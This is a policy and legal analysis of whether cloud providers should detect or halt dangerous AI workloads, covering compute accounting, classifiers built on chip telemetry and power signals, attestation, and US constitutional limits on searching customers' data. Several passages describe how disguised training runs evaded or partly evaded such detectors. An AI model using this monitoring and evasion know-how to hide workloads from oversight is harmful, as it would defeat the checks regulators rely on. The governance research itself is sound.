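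A third possibility is to *license providers*. Heim and colleagues compare this with banking, where a firm needs a charter before it can accept federally insured deposits. They make the comparison when discussing security rules, but a licence could also carry a duty to halt. A regulator could then threaten to withdraw the licence, which is a harsher penalty than a fine. The threat would be weak against the largest companies, because withdrawing AWS's whole licence would cut off hospitals, banks and government offices. The regulator could more easily refuse AWS permission for its next AI data centre. A 2023 post about identity checks on the technology blog Interconnected raised the concern that extra rules for clouds would strengthen the companies that already dominate the market. Heim and colleagues expected a limited effect on competition, since their rules would cover only providers able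 to host very large workloads.

### Whether danger still depends on large-scale computing

If a few companies host most of the dangerous systems, a regulator can supervise those companies closely. Interconnected noted that the United States has more than 4,000 banks but only a handful of cloud providers that matter for AI. Ownership of chips has become more concentrated since then. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

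Training a leading model from scratch still needs a great deal of hardware. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision common in training. At 34% of that maximum, reaching SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take

10²⁶ ÷ (0.34 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million seconds) ≈ 38,000 chips.

Few organisations could assemble such a cluster unnoticed. But the same number is only about 2% of the capacity that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI at the end of 2025, so a run of this size no longer stands out among a leading developer's workloads. A large customer also isn't necessarily a leading developer. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the top labs, although their share is growing.

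The more serious objection is that danger spreads after training. Since January 2026, openly released models have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which compares the gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If a closed model acquires a dangerous ability in January, an open model might have it by the summer. Anyone can download that model, remove its safeguards and run it on a small group of chips, perhaps in an office. File sharing went through a similar change when, as Zittrain describes, newer software worked without any central service that a court could shut down, leaving the law without its usual gatekeeper.

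Training methods also become more efficient, so a fixed computing threshold covers a smaller share of the dangerous models each year. Egan and Heim anticipated this and wanted the government to reassess the threshold regularly. Reassessment helps only up to a point, because a threshold low enough to include every capable model would also include many universities and ordinary businesses, and the advantage of supervising only a few large customers would disappear.

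Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Most of the 2024 research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. A law aimed at final training runs would therefore miss most of this computing.

On the other hand, providers keep some influence after training, because a developer needs machines to run its model for as long as the model has users. Some dangers also grow with the number of copies. A hacking campaign that uses 100,000 AI agents needs far more hardware than one agent does. The claim that dangerous systems depend on large-scale computing therefore still broadly holds for training new leading models and running them in huge numbers, but not for someone who needs a single copy of an existing model for an afternoon to get help making a pathogen.

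Providers only partly meet Kraakman's condition about reliable prevention. A provider can reliably stop a workload on its own machines, but the customer may have copies elsewhere or find a less careful provider.

### Why providers might halt too rarely

Halting a dangerous workload can be worthwhile for society but not for the provider. Suppose that a workload has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, for an expected damage of $1 billion. Halting it for a week would remove the danger, but would cost the provider $70 million in rent and the developer and its users another $400 million. Halting is worth this total cost of $470 million. But if the provider would bear only 1% of any damage, through lawsuits and lost reputation, its own expected loss is $10 million, which is less than the rent it would lose by halting. It would halt voluntarily only if it expected to bear more than 7%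 of the damage.

Cloud providers can have billions of dollars at stake in a contract with one AI customer. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic owes these minimums even if it doesn't use the capacity, but it pays only as the providers deliver that capacity. So a provider that withdrew the machines would probably put its own payments at risk.

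This fits Kraakman's condition about weak private incentives, though not for every danger. If a customer's AI system attacks other customers on the same cloud, the provider has a strong reason to stop it, and AWS's contract already allows for that. The provider has much less reason to act if the likely victims are distant strangers. Supporters of a duty are arguing mainly from incentives. They have no documented cases of a provider knowingly letting a dangerous training run continue, and a provider worried about its reputation might be more cautious than their argument assumes. A heavy penalty for failing to halt could also lead providers to cut off harmless customers to protect themselves.

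### The cost of detection

Kraakman's remaining condition, detection at reasonable cost, is the one most likely to fail. Zittrain summarises three roles that Kraakman distinguished. A *whistleblower* reports possible misconduct to the authorities. A *bouncer* turns away people who fail a simple test. A *chaperone* uses a deep, continuing relationship with its clients to watch and influence what they do.

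Compute providers are well placed to control who gets access to their machines. They can compare a customer's name with an official list, or refuse a large cluster to a developer without the right permit. Lawyers and accountants can also monitor clients for misconduct, because they learn their clients' business in the course of their work. A company that rents out raw machines has a long relationship with its customer too, but it ordinarily learns little about what the customer's models can do. Asking it to find dangerous models would mean asking it to monitor customers with roughly the information needed to control access.

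Innocent third parties lose little when a provider suspends a criminal's account, but they lose a lot when it suspends a leading developer with thousands of business customers. A law that didn't account for those losses would encourage halts that do more harm than good.

### Leaving the duty with developers

Many of these difficulties would disappear if the law placed the duty on developers alone. The developer knows how it trained the model, what its safety tests found and which copies are running. It can disable a single feature, whereas the provider might have to disconnect an entire company. Making one party responsible also prevents the developer and the provider from each assuming that the other will act. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, a law review article about American securities markets, identifies gaps that arise when several firms each do part of the checking.

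Cost is another reason for scepticism. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only if, together with direct liability, it deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives, and that this test is hard to pass, especially when the new liability would be added to existing forms. Large developers already have, or soon will have, safety obligations in California, New York and Illinois, so a legislator would have to show that a further duty on cloud providers adds enough to justify its cost.

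Heim and colleagues reply that their scheme is meant to complement rules for developers, not replace them. The developer would remain responsible for its model, and the provider would be a backstop if the developer fails. The backstop adds less if the two tend to fail on the same workloads. Suppose a developer fails to stop 10 of every 100 dangerous workloads. If the provider fails to stop one of those 10, one workload in 100 continues. If the provider owns shares in the developer and relies on its assurances, it might fail to stop eight of the 10, and eight in 100 would continue.

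A developer-only law also wastes what other people know. The EU's AI Act places duties to correct or suspend an AI system on its provider (in the Act's sense, usually the developer) and on the organisation that deploys it. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), the AI laws it examines do not recognise bystanders as a source of legally valid knowledge. The only company required to listen to an engineer or a victim with good evidence may therefore be the one that has already decided to carry on.

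The argument that only developers should be responsible is a persuasive reason not to make providers search for dangerous workloads, since searching would be expensive and would duplicate work that developers can do better. It is a much weaker reason not to make providers obey a valid order to halt one. A duty to obey adds little cost until an order arrives, and by then the developer has probably already failed to stop the workload.

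### What each duty depends on

The case for a capability duty requires only that the provider controls the machines and that a developer might one day be unable or unwilling to stop a dangerous workload. Supporters don't have to prove that providers would halt workloads too rarely, because the duty doesn't tell providers when to halt them.

Supporters of a duty to halt workloads on an official's order must also show that a provider might refuse or delay acting on a non-binding request. The provider's investments matter less under this duty because an official makes the decision. The spread of cheap models also affects it less, since an official who learns of a dangerous model on eight rented chips can name the account as easily as one using 80,000. Like the other three duties, it does not cover models on private machines.

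A notice duty depends much more on the provider's incentives. Under the milder form, the provider may be judging a customer in which it has invested billions, so independence rules or outside review become essential. The strict form avoids that problem, but the argument must then also assume that the people who send credible notices are usually right.

A monitoring duty needs all four premises, as well as detection at reasonable cost. It would also be weakened more than the other duties if dangerous workloads became small, since a provider can closely examine twenty enormous customers but not a million ordinary ones. One way to limit the burden is to vary the duty with the circumstances. *From Compute to Coercion*, which deals with hostile influence and cyber operations that fall short of war, proposes scaling a provider's duties to the severity and likelihood of harm and to the provider's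 knowledge, control, leverage and reasonably available means. On that approach, a company that runs a model as a managed service could owe more monitoring than one that rents out bare machines, because it knows more and has finer control.

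## How much a provider can see of a customer's workload

A provider that rents out raw machines can measure a chip's electricity use to the watt without knowing whether the chip is training a chess program or a model that could help someone make a pathogen. How well it could recognise a dangerous workload depends on what it can infer from the outside.

### Five layers of information

Heim and colleagues sorted the available information into layers. The outermost layer is the customer's identity, which includes names, billing addresses, card details, and the devices and internet addresses from which people log in. Providers already collect all of this and can use it to check a customer against an official list. But customers can falsify much of it, and it contains no information about the job itself.

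Billing records are more reliable. A provider needs to know which type of chip a customer rented, how many, and for how long to send a correct invoice, so it has these records for everyone. Heim and colleagues judged that customers would find them very difficult or impossible to alter. The records can rule out that a customer with 20 chips for a week is training a leading model from scratch on them, but they can't show whether a customer with 40,000 chips on one fast network is training such a model or serving a chatbot to millions of people.

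To keep their data centres working, providers also measure power draw and the traffic between machines. These readings help distinguish training from inference, because the chips in a training run all compute at the same time and then all exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together. Chatbot requests arrive at irregular times, so peaks in the chips' power use coincide less. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training peaked within about 3% of the maximum power rating, while inference left about 21% spare.

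The chips record how busy their processing cores are, how much memory they use and how hot they get. Standard software can read these measurements, and some providers were already collecting them in 2024. Their reliability depends on who controls the machine, because a customer that rents a whole server and runs its own operating system might be able to falsify what the software reports. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) compares four arrangements. In one, an inspector can trust neither the host computer nor the chip. The other three offer some basis for trust but often reveal little detail about what the chip is doing.

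The innermost layer is the customer's code and data, including the training data, the run's settings and the finished weights. It is the only layer with direct evidence of what a model has learned to do, but providers don't normally inspect any of it. Whether the law would let them is a separate question.

### Compute accounting

Billing records are enough for a rough estimate of how much computing a customer has done, which Heim and colleagues call *compute accounting*. The provider multiplies four numbers:

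operations = chips × peak speed × share of peak used × seconds

For 60,000 H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, working at 34% of that peak for 90 days (7.776 million seconds), the sum is

60,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.34 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations.

Heim and colleagues say that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s to reach 10²⁶ operations under the same assumptions, but the earlier calculation for SB 1047's threshold gives about 38,000. They don't state what peak speed they used. Their number would be right if the chips averaged about 22% of the peak speed given here instead of 34%. By the lower estimate, a customer with 40,000 chips could pass the threshold in 86 days, and a regulator who watched only customers with 60,000 or more would miss it.

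A provider knows exactly how many chips a customer rents and for how long. The share of peak speed those chips reach is less certain, and a provider with only invoices has to assume it. A provider can estimate it better by reading counters of the instructions a chip has executed or the data it has moved to and from memory. Power draw is a poorer measure, because a chip's electricity use doesn't rise in proportion to the work it does.

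Even an exact total of a customer's computing use only sets an upper limit on the size of any one job. A customer that has used 10²⁶ operations may have trained one very large model, trained ten smaller ones, or spent three months answering users' questions. So compute accounting can show that a customer hasn't trained a model above a threshold on a given provider's machines, but it can't confirm that the customer has. Customers can also split work between providers so that no single one sees the total. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record how fast a customer uses computing power as well as how much, and to share information with each other in ways that protect customers' privacy.

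To break a customer's total down by job, the provider has to know which chips are working together. Engineers have already solved this problem for commercial reasons. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that researchers at Huawei Cloud and the Chinese University of Hong Kong built to find faults that slow down training. The system has been running on a large shared training platform since October 2024. The platform's operators know which machines each customer rents, but not how many jobs the customer is running on them.

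LLMPrism starts from logs that network switches already keep, which list the sender, receiver, time and size of each transfer. Chips in one training job exchange data with each other but not with chips in other jobs, so the system sorts chips into groups by linking every pair that communicates. Traffic inside a single machine never reaches the switches, which can make one job look like several groups, so the system merges groups that occupy exactly the same machines.

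On a cluster of 2,880 chips, the system picked out 19 jobs from one minute of traffic, and the engineers confirmed the result with the teams running those jobs. In five jobs of 1,024 chips each, the system also worked out how the customer had divided the training among the chips. In a further test, it reconstructed the timing of each training step with an error of under 0.3%.

That is strong evidence that a provider can measure the size of a training job without inspecting its contents. It is weaker evidence that a provider can recognise training, because the platform exists for training language models and the system did not have to distinguish training from other work. The engineers could also check the system's accuracy only on their own organisation's jobs, because outside customers kept their settings private.

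### Workload classification

*Workload classification* means working out what kind of job a customer is running. For AI, the useful categories are small experiments, large training runs, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on less data) and inference. A provider can write simple rules, such as classifying a job as probably large-scale training if it keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with a repeating pattern of traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. It can also train a machine-learning classifier on recordings of jobs whose type it already knows.

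Heim and colleagues cite a classifier with 95% accuracy as evidence that this can work. The figure comes from *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022), which used recordings from a supercomputer at MIT. According to *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), researchers ran common neural networks on the machine themselves, labelled the resulting 3,430 jobs by hand, and logged seven readings from each chip, including temperature, memory use and power draw.

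The classifiers then had to identify which of 26 network designs each job was training. All the labelled jobs were AI training, so the 95% figure does not measure how well the classifiers can tell training from inference, or AI from a weather simulation, which is what a regulator would want to know.

A provider also has to recognise a dangerous job early enough to halt it. Tang and colleagues' best method for a minute from the middle of a job was 93% accurate, but it was only 82% accurate on the first minute, possibly because all jobs begin with similar steps such as loading data. Weiss and colleagues reached 95% by averaging readings over the whole job, which is fine for a report written afterwards but too late to halt the job. Weiss and colleagues also appear to have divided the recordings by chip and not by job, so a job using several chips could appear in both the training and test data.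 If so, accuracy on new jobs is probably somewhat lower.

Heim and colleagues were cautious about applying such results to a commercial cloud. The researchers had mostly generated their own data, using more uniform software than real customers do, and had tested few types and sizes of hardware. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

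### Why 95% accuracy can produce mostly false alarms

Suppose a provider hosts 10,000 jobs, and 10 of them are large training runs that the law requires it to report. Its classifier misjudges 5% of the reportable jobs and 5% of the others.

- Of the 10 reportable jobs, it flags 9 or 10.
- Of the other 9,990, it flags 5%, or about 500.

Only about one alarm in 54 is correct, even though the classifier is as accurate as advertised. Ordinary jobs outnumber reportable ones by 999 to 1, so a small error rate on ordinary jobs produces far more false alarms than true ones. The provider would need to cut that error rate to about 0.1% to get as many true alarms as false ones.

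If the law covers only very large jobs, billing records can remove most of the problem. If just 50 of the 10,000 jobs use enough chips to pass the reporting threshold, the provider can ignore the rest. Applied to those 50, the same classifier would raise about two false alarms alongside its nine or ten true ones. The provider could even skip the classifier and phone all 50 customers. But billing records can't narrow the search in this way for small jobs. A provider looking for one dangerous model on eight chips has to search among thousands of customers who also rent eight chips, and would again get hundreds of false alarms. Each false alarm costs money to investigate, and much more if the provider halts the job.

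### Newer measurements from power and chip signals

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether they could distinguish AI training from other workloads by reading nine counters once a second on Nvidia chips. They made 1,404 recordings of training, inference and non-AI work such as video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The recordings covered nine chip models, in machines ranging from a laptop to data centre servers with eight chips. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, catching 98.9% of training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of other work.

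If those rates held for the provider with 10,000 jobs, it would still get about 306 false alarms along with its 10 true ones. It could require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but then it would miss more real training while reducing the false alarms.

Rahman and Tajdari also tried to evade their own classifier over five rounds. Against the hardest disguises, which they designed with knowledge of how the classifier worked, it detected between 43% and 87% of training when it had not been trained on that type of disguise. After they trained it on examples, it detected all of them. When training was spread over several chips, it detected at least 99.6% of disguised work, even when the disguise was new. This is encouraging for detecting frontier training, which always uses many chips, although eight chips are far fewer than 40,000.

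All these results depend on the counter readings being genuine. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided that dependence by clamping a sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200, a newer chip than the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models the classifier had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was the update to the model's weights at the end of each step, which does not happen during inference.

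A cloud company that owns its data centre can usually trust its own power meters. An outside sensor is more useful to an inspector who doesn't trust the cloud company, for example because the same company is developing the model. Gargiulo and Kulp used only one chip, and they say the method has not yet been shown to work on other devices and designs.

An inspector can ask the operator to declare its work and then look for anything else, rather than train a classifier to recognize forbidden work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 GPU with 23.4 hours of recordings. He recorded the GPU's electric current during permitted work, which was inference and idling, and then ran a monitor that raised an alarm when the current stopped resembling those recordings. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference,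 typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

One event is too few to establish a rate. But if the rate were the same on 100,000 chips, the inspector would receive more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. An inspector looking for a large training run could probably discard most of them by ignoring any alarm that did not come from many chips at once.

The larger weakness is the initial recording. When Kimpson left idling out of it, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, so an inspector would at least know that something was wrong. When he contaminated the recording with training, the monitor could miss hidden training without warning. A cloud customer that changes its software every week would also need new recordings every week, so the method might suit a treaty inspector at a fixed site better than a company with thousands of customers.

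A single meter for an entire building would be much cheaper. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythm of large training runs, in which power rises during computation and falls during communication in a cycle of about one second. The rhythm drifts as chips slow down or overheat, so they used a sonar method for tracking a tone that changes pitch. When the operator was not hiding anything, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

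The most effective disguise tested hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detection method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computing power to train an equally good model. That would be a large added expense for a run that already costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

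These figures come from simulated power readings, because the researchers had no measurements from a real facility. The method detects a rhythm in power use, so other machinery with a similar cycle can be mistaken for training. A meter on a whole building also can't show which of several customers is responsible. The method would work best at a site with a single tenant, where the provider already knows whose job is running.

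All these studies rely on the distinction between training and inference, which may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that their signals may become harder to separate as the two converge. In much current training, a model attempts problems many times and learns from the successful attempts, and the attempts are themselves inference. Developers also get better answers from finished models by letting them compute for longer, so a system's abilities depend less on training alone. A regulator could then learn little about how capable a system is from a classifier that correctly labels its job as inference.

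### Why the signals don't show danger

Two developers could rent identical clusters and train models of the same size, one on ordinary internet text and the other on the same kind of text plus a large collection of papers on making viruses more infectious. Both runs would use the same number of chips for the same number of days, and their power use would rise and fall in the same way. A provider could determine the kind and size of both jobs very accurately and still not know which model could help someone make a pathogen.

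A workload's size is a rough guide to its danger, because new abilities have tended to appear first in the models trained with the most computing power. For a model already in use, the amount of computing indicates how many copies are running and how fast. Size can therefore justify asking a large customer questions, but it can't show whether the workload is dangerous. Most very large jobs are ordinary commercial work, and a small job can run a dangerous model that somebody else trained.

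A provider with full access to a model's weights would not be much better off at first, because nobody can read a model's abilities directly from its weights. Someone has to run and test the model, with help from specialists in subjects such as virology or computer security, and then judge how well its safeguards work and who will be able to use it. The developer has usually done at least some of this already.

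Legislators have sometimes overlooked this problem. Lu (2025) notes in *Compute Monitoring* that the US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required providers to report training runs based partly on the model's capabilities, without specifying how anyone would determine those capabilities. A provider could use its invoices to comply with a reporting rule based on computing power, but to report on capabilities it would have to question the customer or look at the customer's data.

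Network traffic, even when encrypted, can sometimes reveal more than the kind and size of a job. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) tested whether an eavesdropper could tell what a team of AI agents was doing from the encrypted messages between the agents and their language model. The size, timing and pattern of the messages were enough to identify which of ten tasks the team was performing about 85% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. A provider could therefore learn more from traffic logs than its customers might expect. But knowing the task is still a poor way to judge danger, because a team of agents searching software for security flaws may belong to a criminal gang or to the company that wrote the software.

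The same limits apply when someone warns a provider about a workload. Suppose an engineer reports that an account is using 5,000 chips to train a model with dangerous biological skills, and that the run began on Monday. The provider can confirm from its own records that the account has 5,000 chips and that they began working together on Monday. A match would make the warning more credible, but to assess the claim about biological skills, the provider would still have to rely on the engineer's evidence or ask the developer.

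### Screening in managed model services

By contrast, a provider that runs the model itself processes every request as readable text. It can therefore check what users ask for and what the model answers, and several providers already do.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes how AWS checks for misuse on Bedrock, where customers can use models from many developers. AWS may use automated tools to look for violations of its own terms or the developer's. How much customer traffic it keeps depends on the model. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all requests and answers for up to 30 days for automated checks, and its staff may read those that a classifier flags. For most OpenAI models on the service, it keeps only flagged traffic, also for up to 30 days. If AWS suspects a violation, it may email the customer for an explanation, and it may suspend access if the customer breaks the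 terms or doesn't reply.

Most models on Bedrock do not require human review. According to AWS's *Data retention*, some developers require customers to agree to it before using their models. For a model without this requirement, such as Claude Opus 4.8, AWS keeps no data for human review. Some customers can also get an exemption from the requirement for Fable 5 and 5.1, which in one programme lasts until the end of 2026. In these cases the developer decides, through a contract, how closely the compute provider watches.

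On Microsoft's equivalent service, software analyses requests and answers for harmful content and for patterns that suggest misuse. Authorised employees may review what the software flags, but Microsoft does not do this for customers it has approved for "modified abuse monitoring". Singh (2025), a Microsoft employee, wrote in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* that the company kept requests and answers for up to 30 days, except those from approved customers. The exemption may be reasonable for a hospital with confidential records, but it also means a large customer can be among the least closely monitored.

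AWS applies a lighter form of screening to some of its customers' own models. Its Nova Forge service lets a business develop its own version of Amazon's Nova models. When the business runs that version on AWS's hosting service, AWS may check the inputs and outputs with automated classifiers. It doesn't store this data or let its staff read it, according to its *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*. Screening is therefore technically possible even for a model unique to one customer, as long as the provider runs the software that handles the requests.

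Even a low error rate produces many false alarms when a provider screens millions of requests. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* describes a public dataset of language-model traffic on Microsoft's cloud that contains more than 44 million requests over nine days, or nearly five million a day. A filter that wrongly flagged one harmless request in 1,000 would produce about 4,900 false alarms a day from that traffic. Providers can look for repeated patterns within an account before they involve a person, but that gives a careful wrongdoer more time.

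A cloud company can screen users' requests to find out whether someone is trying to write malicious software, but this doesn't show what a developer is training on rented machines elsewhere in the same building. The company also ordinarily can't screen requests that users send straight to a developer such as Anthropic, though the developer can.

### Confidential computing

Customers have long been able to encrypt data in storage and as it crosses a network, but an ordinary processor has to decrypt data before computing with it, which leaves the data exposed while it is in use. *Confidential computing* protects data during use as well. The hardware sets aside an area, called a trusted execution environment, that other software on the machine cannot read, including the software the cloud company uses to manage its servers. Nvidia's H100 and data centre processors from Intel and AMD have this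 feature.

Lu reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer confidential computing, and that Amazon and Microsoft also let customers hold their own encryption keys. She says that on AWS's confidential system, no employee can access the data a customer is processing, and maintenance staff can use only a small set of commands that don't expose it. A provider selling such a system could comply with a law requiring it to inspect the code and data inside only by weakening the protection for every customer. It would still know who the customer was, how many chips they rented and how much power those chips drew, so compute accounting would still work.

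The same hardware could also let a customer prove something about its workload without giving up the code or data. This relies on a procedure called attestation:

1. The customer loads a program into the protected area, for instance a standard test of whether a model will help with building a weapon.
2. The chip calculates a short digital fingerprint of the program and signs it with a secret key stored in the hardware.
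3. The program tests the customer's model and produces a result, which the hardware signs as well.
4. The provider or a regulator checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved test.

The checker learns that an unaltered copy of the test ran on this model and what it scored, but doesn't see the model or its answers. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers might similarly prove that they did or did not train a model on a particular dataset. In 2024, they said that nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use, and that methods for checking training were less developed than those for checking finished models.

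Attestation would let a provider ask customers for proof that they had met safety requirements instead of searching their workloads for danger. For example, a law could forbid a provider to rent out a very large cluster unless the customer showed that its last model had passed a required test. The provider would check a signature, which requires no knowledge of virology. Someone else would have to choose the tests and set the pass mark, and a model could pass every test and still have a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to test for.

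It is also much easier to prove that a workload ran than to prove that nothing else did. A signed test result shows what ran in one protected area, but the customer may be training another model on the next rack. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one possible solution, in which special hardware would account for all the computing a chip had done, but the design is still at an early stage. Until something like it exists, customers can use attestation to reassure their provider, but those with something to hide can decline unless the law makes proof a condition of renting the machines.

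## Customer confidentiality, trust and the limits on searching

Even when a provider could see more of a customer's workload, it may have promised not to look. Hospitals keep patient records on rented machines, and AI developers keep the weights of unreleased models there, partly because providers promise not to access them. The trust objection to a halting duty is that punishing providers for failing to halt dangerous workloads gives them a reason to search for such workloads despite this promise. Customers who expect a search will encrypt everything, move to another company or never rent from a cloud at all.

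If every step held, the duty would defeat its purpose by leaving providers knowing less about the most sensitive workloads than they do now. But any step could fail. The promise of confidentiality might already have large exceptions, a provider might be able to halt a workload without reading anything, and worried customers might complain but stay.

### What the providers promise

To support its promise not to use customers' content, AWS prohibits its employees from accessing customer data remotely, even for maintenance, and designs its systems to prevent such access. It makes exceptions when the customer requests access or when access is needed to prevent fraud and abuse or comply with the law. According to AWS's *Data Privacy FAQs*, the company tries to redirect any government demand for content to the customer. If it has to hand over the content, it warns the customer first, unless the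 law forbids this, so that the customer can go to court.

Microsoft denies its support staff access to customer data by default on Azure, its cloud service. Staff have no accounts on customers' virtual machines, and when a support case requires access, Microsoft grants it temporarily and audits it. Customers can also turn on Customer Lockbox, which requires the customer's approval before staff can see the data. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), Microsoft admits it could bypass this approval in an emergency or for legal reasons.

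Google may process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services. Lu considers Google's terms less explicit about access than its rivals' terms.

A statute that ordered inspection would not force AWS to break its contract, because customers have already accepted an exception for legal requirements. But its confidentiality promise would protect customers much less, since an exception that now covers a small number of legal demands would apply to every customer all the time. Microsoft received 190 legal demands for enterprise customers' data in the second half of 2025. It had to disclose content in 45 cases, none of which involved Azure content belonging to a commercial, public-sector or educational customer. AWS's *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act* reports no disclosures to the US government of enterprise or government content stored outside the country since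 the company began counting in 2020. These are the companies' own figures, but they suggest that governments rarely get business customers' cloud content through legal demands.

### When a provider's search becomes the government's

In the United States, a law requiring providers to look inside workloads would face constitutional challenges. Lu, writing in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, begins with the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches by the government but not by private companies. A provider may search its customers' files for its own reasons and report what it finds. But if it searches mainly to help the government, courts treat it as a government agent, and the search must meet the standards for a police search, which often requires a warrant.

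The Supreme Court has not given a clear test for telling these situations apart. Some federal appeals courts ask whether the government knew about the search and accepted it, and whether the company meant to help the government or itself. Others ask, among other things, whether the government compelled the search.

Most of the relevant cases concern images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online companies to report these images when they find them, but not to search for them. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), an appeals court held that Google acted privately when it scanned a user's files, because no statute compelled the scanning. In *United States v. Bebris* (2021), another court accepted Facebook's brief statement that it had an independent business purpose for monitoring its platform.

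Lu concludes that the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would not have turned providers into government agents, because it required them to report only the training runs they knew about. That may slightly understate the risk, since the department also expected providers to look for such runs. A law that made providers inspect customers' training data would be much more vulnerable to the claim that it turned them into government agents.

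The government could reply that a provider that looks for violations is protecting its own business, since the big providers' acceptable use policies already ban many harmful activities. But the leading providers have given no public sign that they examine the content of the models their customers train. The government would struggle to persuade a court that they had started doing so for private reasons just as a new statute required it.

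A monitoring duty could undermine prosecutions, because the more firmly a law compels a search, the more likely a court is to exclude the results. Even a voluntary search can lead to legal problems. If software flags a training run and no employee checks it, officials who open the files without a warrant may be searching further than the company did. Appeals courts have split on this question in cases about flagged files.

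### Usage records, encrypted content and consent

The Fourth Amendment protects information only where a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy. A customer that encrypts its data plainly expects privacy, but courts have not settled whether that expectation is reasonable for data in the cloud. Some commentators compare encrypted data to a locked briefcase, which the police usually can't open without a warrant. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encrypting a text is more like writing it in a foreign language, which has never earned it constitutional protection. His critics reply that an investigator can learn a language but can't guess a modern encryption key. In later decisions about mobile phones, the Supreme Court counted the amount and sensitivity of digital data in favour of privacy.

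Usage records have less protection under the *third-party doctrine*, which removes Fourth Amendment protection from information that people voluntarily give to someone else. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court distinguished the numbers a caller dials, which the phone company needs for its business, from what the caller says. Lu expects courts to treat a customer's usage logs, payment details and the amount of computing power they buy like dialled numbers, and to treat encrypted content like what the caller says.

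That distinction helps anyone drafting a reporting law, because a provider can estimate the size of a training run from unprotected records. But the boundary may shift. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court protected phone location records even though the phone company held them, partly because they revealed so much about a person's life. Detailed network traffic logs might deserve similar protection, since they can sometimes reveal what a customer's AI agents are doing even when the messages are encrypted.

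A provider could try to avoid these questions by obtaining consent through its terms of service. Lu finds the courts divided:

- In *United States v. Bohannon* (2020), a federal court in California held that a user of Microsoft's file storage had consented to a scan by accepting terms that let Microsoft access his files to enforce its rules.
- In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), an appeals court held that an email company's right to access messages did not end its customers' expectation of privacy in them.
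- In *United States v. DiTomasso* (2014), a New York federal court looked at how clearly each company had warned its users. It distinguished a policy that mentioned law enforcement in passing from one that made clear the company would actively help the police.

Lu thinks the current AWS, Microsoft and Google terms may be too vague to count as consent, because none of the three companies says in them that it will monitor content for law enforcement. Providers could quickly add such a statement. AWS, for example, can amend its standard agreement by posting a new version on its website. The worry that nobody reads such terms is also weaker for an AI developer whose lawyers negotiated the contract. But if the law required every provider to include the same clause, a customer could refuse it only by giving up cloud computing, and a court might doubt that its consent was voluntary.

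A judge can still issue a warrant for a particular customer's data, and courts allow routine inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated trades, such as mining and selling firearms. If Congress licensed large training runs, the government might argue that AI development belonged in the same category. But the Supreme Court has kept that category small, and in 2015 it refused to add hotels.

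### Forced decryption and free speech

Providers could also bring their own First Amendment claim, because the amendment restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. Lu expects a simple reporting rule to survive. Under a Supreme Court test from 1985, the government may require a business to disclose factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is justified and not too burdensome. A requirement to report the date of a training run and the number of chips it used should pass this test. A requirement to give an opinion on whether the model could help criminals might fail, because the provider would have to make a judgement it can't be sure of. If it did, a court would probably examine the law more strictly.

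Lu's more ambitious claim concerns encryption. If customers hold their own keys, a provider could inspect their data only by building a way around the encryption (a backdoor). In 2016, the FBI demanded that Apple write software to bypass the security of a gunman's iPhone, and Apple's supporters argued that this would be compelled speech. The FBI got into the phone by other means, so the court never fully resolved the issue.

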